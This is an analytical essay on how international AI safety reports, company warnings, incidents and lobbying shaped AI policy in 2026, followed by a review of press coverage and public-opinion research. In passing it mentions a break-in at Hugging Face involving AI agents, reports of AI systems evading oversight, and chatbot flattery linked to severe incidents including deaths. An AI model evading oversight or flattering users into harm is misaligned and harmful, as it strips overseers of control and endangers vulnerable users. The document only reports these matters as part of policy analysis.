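In 2026, incidents led to action faster than reports did. In May 2024, the interim International AI Safety Report described loss of control, but the UK government did not announce its new work on serious incidents with AI agents until October 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

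A real incident has advantages over a report in persuading policymakers. It harmed specific people on a specific date, and a minister who ignores it may have to explain why when the next one happens. It also removes the common objection that the danger is only theoretical.

The reports may still have affected the response. An official who has read about AI systems evading oversight will understand more quickly what happened at Hugging Face. Bengio's team and the UN panel can also help officials avoid overreacting to the latest event by covering risks that have not yet produced a dramatic case. Nobody has measured either effect. Researchers could start by interviewing the officials who planned the UK's October announcement.

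#### Company warnings

Companies often have newer evidence than the reports. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown between the March 2025 draft of the California advice and the final version in June. They relied heavily on what companies had published about their own models. OpenAI, for example, expected its models to soon be able to help novices create known biological threats, and Google reported that a model had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks.

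These warnings are persuasive because companies seem to be making them against their own interests. But outsiders can't easily check them, and a company may gain from seeming to have the most powerful model. An independent report can help policymakers decide how much weight to give such warnings, if it comes out soon enough. In this case, the International AI Safety Report was already five months old, so the advisers had to interpret the new documents themselves.

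#### Lobbying and access

Companies also have better access to political leaders. In June 2026 the French government invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a working lunch with leaders at the G7 summit. About three weeks later, a new UN-backed commission that pairs chief executives with heads of state held its first meeting in Geneva. By contrast, the organisers of the 2025 Paris summit left Bengio's presentation off the official programme.

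Lobbying is much harder to trace than a citation because most of it happens in private, but two California bills offer some evidence of its influence. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, and later signed the narrower SB 53, which Anthropic publicly endorsed. This does not prove that companies decided the outcome, since Newsom had other reasons for the veto and many people outside the industry also disliked SB 1047. But SB 53 requires little that the largest developers had not already promised to do.

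The EU's decisions in 2026 also show the limits of reports, since a warning that governance is too slow does not help officials write standards faster. That summer, the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The UN panel had just reported that methods of governing AI agents were falling behind.

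Incidents seem to have had the most influence on when governments acted, and companies on how strict the rules were. The reports mainly affected how people described the risks. These conclusions rest on a few cases, and a private briefing based on a report could have mattered a great deal without leaving a public trace.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

People who want AI policy to follow the evidence disagree about what to do while the evidence is weak. Bommasani and colleagues argue for basing policy on evidence, which they define broadly to include computer simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and lessons from other industries, as well as harms that have already happened. As an example, they say people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

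In their view, evidence helps governments aim rules at real problems and avoid burdening companies needlessly. Bommasani adds in the separate paper on scientific consensus that governments have made important policies without consulting scientists. Bommasani accepts that evidence and agreement often emerge slowly, and wants researchers to pursue both more aggressively so that governments don't have to act without them.

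Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to this way of thinking in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is valuable, but warn that a high standard of proof can delay regulation and lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. AI companies control much of the relevant information, so a government that waits for proof may be relying on companies to provide evidence against themselves. Tobacco companies benefited from a similar delay for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled.

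Bommasani and colleagues also use the tobacco example, and conclude from it that governments should require openness early. The two sides are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, for example by making companies document their models and report incidents. The California advisers recommended many of the same measures.

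#### When waiting makes sense

A simple example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a law would cost companies $100 million a year. Officials think there is a 20% chance that the risk is real, in which case the law would prevent $1 billion of harm a year. A study could settle the question within a year. (The figures are invented.)

| Policy | Expected net benefit in the first year | In each later year | Total over five years |
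|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the law and never repeal it | $100 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Wait for the study, then decide | $0 | $180 million | $720 million |
| Pass the law, and repeal it if the study finds no risk | $100 million | $180 million | $820 million |
| Wait, but nobody does the study | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The law's expected net benefit is 20% of $1 billion, minus its $100 million cost. After the study, officials would keep or pass the law only if the risk were real, which gives a 20% chance of gaining $900 million.

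Waiting is better than passing a law that nobody will repeal, but worse than passing one that legislators will repeal if it proves unnecessary. Those who want to wait should therefore explain why a mistaken law would be hard to reverse. They sometimes can, because laws create agencies, compliance firms and habits that remain after the laws are no longer needed.

The last row represents Casper and colleagues' main worry, that the study may never happen if only companies have the data and no law requires them to share it. The example also assumes that a year's delay costs only money. If the harm could be catastrophic and permanent, as with the worst biological attacks, the case for acting early is stronger.

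#### California as a test

California tried something close to both approaches. Newsom vetoed the first bill in September 2024, and his demand for better analysis delayed legislation by a year, until he signed SB 53 in September 2025. The new law should produce evidence through published safety plans and incident reports, but it omits the first bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement.

Supporters of evidence-based policy can fairly say that the delay was short and ended in a law. But their critics have the better argument about the audits, which would also have produced evidence, probably of a better kind than companies' own reports. A lack of evidence justifies caution about banning a model, but it is a poor reason to drop a rule that would let outsiders inspect it.

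The dispute is harder to resolve for rules that restrict what companies can build or release. The EU's code leans towards caution. Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty should not prevent action against a serious danger. Developers who sign the code agree not to release a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. Kratsios's dismissal of "speculative risks" instead puts the burden of proof on those who warn of the risks.

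## What the public gets from them

Most people who learn about the international AI reports probably do so from a summary or a news article, not from the full 220 pages of the 2026 International AI Safety Report or the 59 pages of the UN panel's report. The shorter versions reach readers in many countries, but some make the evidence sound firmer than it is. There is no good evidence that either report has changed public opinion, and the UK's AI Risk Register is very unlikely to have done so because the government has not published it.

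### How the findings reach people

At the launch of the UN report in July 2026, co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel had written it for governments, its "primary audience", and for the public, according to a United Nations transcript. Both reports open with an executive summary of three pages, and the UN panel offers its summary in all six official UN languages. Other organisations then shorten or repackage the findings:

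- News services. UN News' *AI explained* is a plain-language article about the UN report. The United Nations in India and the UN's information centre for Western Europe republished it.
- Press releases. A Vietnamese business publication ran the release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report largely unchanged, as PR Newswire's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026).
- Civil society groups. The Nigerian organisation Media Rights Agenda summarised the UN report in *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.
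- Teaching. An American academic journal, *The Journal of Social Encounters*, published a four-page version by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In England, the Macclesfield branch of the University of the Third Age, a learning network for retired people, posted a copy of a Guardian article about the February report.

Schools could reach far more people, but the UN panel reports that few teach AI literacy. Existing courses focus on technical skills, and independent researchers have rarely tested whether the courses work.

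Neither team seems to have published figures for downloads, readers or press coverage, so outsiders can't tell whether the full texts reached thousands of people or millions, or which translations people used. Publishing download counts for each language would take almost no effort and would help the teams decide what to translate next.

### The February report in the press

The Guardian's coverage of the 2026 International AI Safety Report was careful. Milmo (2026), in *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’*, picked out seven findings and explained that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Only one of the seven, on safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, was mainly about managing risks, although risk management takes up about a third of the report. By contrast, the headline of *AI Safety Report 2026*, from the German technology site heise online, called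 existing safety practices "insufficient".

*Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), published in China Daily, presented international coordination as a central theme and gave China's own safety framework a separate heading. It described the report's 100 or so experts as "nominated or supported by" more than 30 countries and organisations. Only the members of the advisory panel are nominees, so this wording makes the report seem more official than it is.

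Several outlets led with AI companions, which take up only part of a seven-page section of the report. Politico's headline was "AI chatbots are not your friends, experts warn", according to an extract on a blog by Currier (2026). Politico reported that top scientists saw emotional bonds with chatbots as a problem that politicians "need to take seriously". In Romania, Spotmedia based its article *AI chatbots are not our friends* on Politico's. Bengio and colleagues do not tell politicians what to do in the report, though one of them may have said something like this in an interview. Companions were still a reasonable subject to choose, since many readers use chatbots or have children who do.

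#### Whether chatbots make people lonely

The Irish Examiner's *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions, says report* overstated the evidence. Its first sentence said that using AI as a companion "is making some more lonely" and reducing their social contact. Bengio and colleagues had described the evidence as mixed, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

Milmo, writing about the same report in the Guardian, told readers there was no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental health problems. A parent who read only the Irish Examiner would have come away with a much firmer conclusion than one who read only the Guardian. An accurate headline could have been "Heavy chatbot users are often lonelier, but nobody knows why".

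### The July report in the press

Other writers strengthened the UN panel's wording when they repeated it. The technology site The Next Web (2026) wrote in a headline that the panel "warns the window to govern the technology is closing", which is almost the reverse of what the panel had written.

| Subject | UN panel's report | UN News explainer | The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left to act | The window to coordinate global oversight "remains open" | Open, but it "may not stay that way for long" | The window "is closing" (headline) |
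| Chatbots and mental health | Flattery by chatbots "has been linked to" severe incidents, including deaths | Some systems reinforce harmful beliefs, "leading to mental health crises" | Such systems cause "mental-health harms" |
| Independent testing | Without it, safety largely depends on developers' goodwill | Stronger evaluation is "needed" | The panel "calls for" it |

The panel's discussion of the evidence dilemma partly supports the headline. But the panel set no deadline, and Ressa told journalists at the launch that "the window to act is open". The UN's own news service made the first change in wording, so the press is not solely to blame. The second row of the table is more worrying because changing "linked to" to "leading to" presents chatbots as the cause of the harm, which the original wording left open.

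The launch also mixed the scientists' findings with a politician's advice. UN News (2026) quoted Secretary-General António Guterres as telling governments "do not wait". The attribution was correct, but a reader could easily mistake the advice for the panel's conclusion.

At the press conference, reporters repeatedly asked what governments should do, but Ressa and Yoshua Bengio declined to recommend anything. A reporter from the news agency AFP pointed out that climate scientists had spent years describing the problem without getting enough action. Bengio replied that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the panel.

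The panel's text is less restrained than its co-chairs were. It describes AI agents as a change that "demands action" and says "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. Journalists therefore had grounds to write that the panel "calls for" something.

Ressa told the reporters that careful, evidence-based warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose out to louder ones. She had offered them three headlines: the pace of AI is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. All three concern dangers, although the report discusses benefits at length. Anyone who wants balanced coverage should probably give journalists a headline about the benefits too.

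### What surveys show

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 25 countries in early 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Concern was highest in countries such as the United States and Italy, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited.

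The reports cannot have caused the rise in American concern about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023, before governments commissioned the first International AI Safety Report. In June 2025, after the interim report and the first full edition appeared, it was 50%. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a much more obvious explanation.

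Americans seem to trust scientists more than they trust the government or companies. In a Pew survey published in January 2026, about three quarters had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. In an earlier survey published in April 2025, 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

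These figures are only a rough guide to whom people would believe about AI risk. The questions were about whether each group acts well, not whether it gives accurate information. The question about scientists also covered every field, and people may trust a cancer researcher more than an AI researcher who works for a technology company.

None of these surveys asked whether people had heard of the reports. Researchers could test whether a report changes opinion by surveying the same people before and after its publication and asking which of them had seen any coverage.

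### Experiments with messages about AI risk

Some critics of the International AI Safety Report's focus on extreme risks fear that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

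The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

The sample was large enough to detect quite a small distraction effect. The researchers also had no obvious wish to defend warnings of catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hoes calling such warnings "sci-fi doom".

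But reading a few headlines is very different from seeing such warnings for months. A survey of individuals also cannot show whether concern about catastrophe takes up politicians' time or research money that would otherwise go to present harms. Because the experiments tested adding a warning, not leaving out a subject, they don't show whether the narrower scope of the 2026 edition reduced interest in bias or privacy.

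A message that raises concern may still not persuade anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on just over a thousand people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings of extinction the least. This was a much smaller test, and several of the researchers work for campaigning or communications organisations, which have an interest in finding a message that works. People's statements about what would move them are also weak evidence of what they will do.

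In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that trust fell only slightly when people learned that a figure was uncertain. Their five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people and used subjects such as unemployment and migration rather than AI. Trust fell mostly when the researchers described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a range of numbers. This suggests that the AI reports could include more numerical ranges in their summaries without losing much credibility.

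### Who is poorly served

#### Readers outside rich countries

The six UN languages do not include Hindi, Bengali, Portuguese or Swahili, so hundreds of millions of people cannot read even the panel's summary in their own language. A quarter of the world's population is offline and would need to hear about the findings from the radio, a teacher or a local organisation.

Translation would solve only part of the problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-language settings, and that policies based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. A Kenyan shopkeeper who read the report in Swahili would still be reading about young American workers and Danish wages. The panel does give one East African example, a scam that uses mobile money and local languages, which safeguards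 built for other countries might miss. Short supplements by researchers in each region would probably help such readers more than a translation of the whole report.

#### People harmed by the omitted risks

The 2026 International AI Safety Report no longer has a section on bias, so it offers little help to a job applicant rejected by biased software. The UN report is more useful to that applicant because the panel explains that people often cannot find out how an AI system reached a decision about them, which makes it harder to hold anyone legally responsible. Neither report has a section on copyright, so an illustrator whose pictures a company has used to train a model will find even less help in them.

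#### Readers who need advice

A parent who wants to know whether a lonely teenager should use a chatbot needs a recommendation, which a summary of conflicting studies does not provide. Businesses can get one from paid advisers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026: what businesses should know*, the law firm Hill Dickinson advises companies that buy or use AI to strengthen their contracts and oversight now. This advice is probably sensible, although law firms earn money from this sort of work.

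The UN report does give ordinary users one clear piece of advice, which is not to treat a chatbot's confident tone as evidence that it is right. The panel put this in a box on page 30, in an explanation of how language models work. The panel also reports that about one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, so the advice belongs in the summary.

The panel's mandate prevents it from prescribing policy to governments, but a page of tips for users would probably not break that rule. Health services, schools and charities are better placed to give more detailed advice, because they know what support is available locally and can update their advice without waiting for the next annual report.
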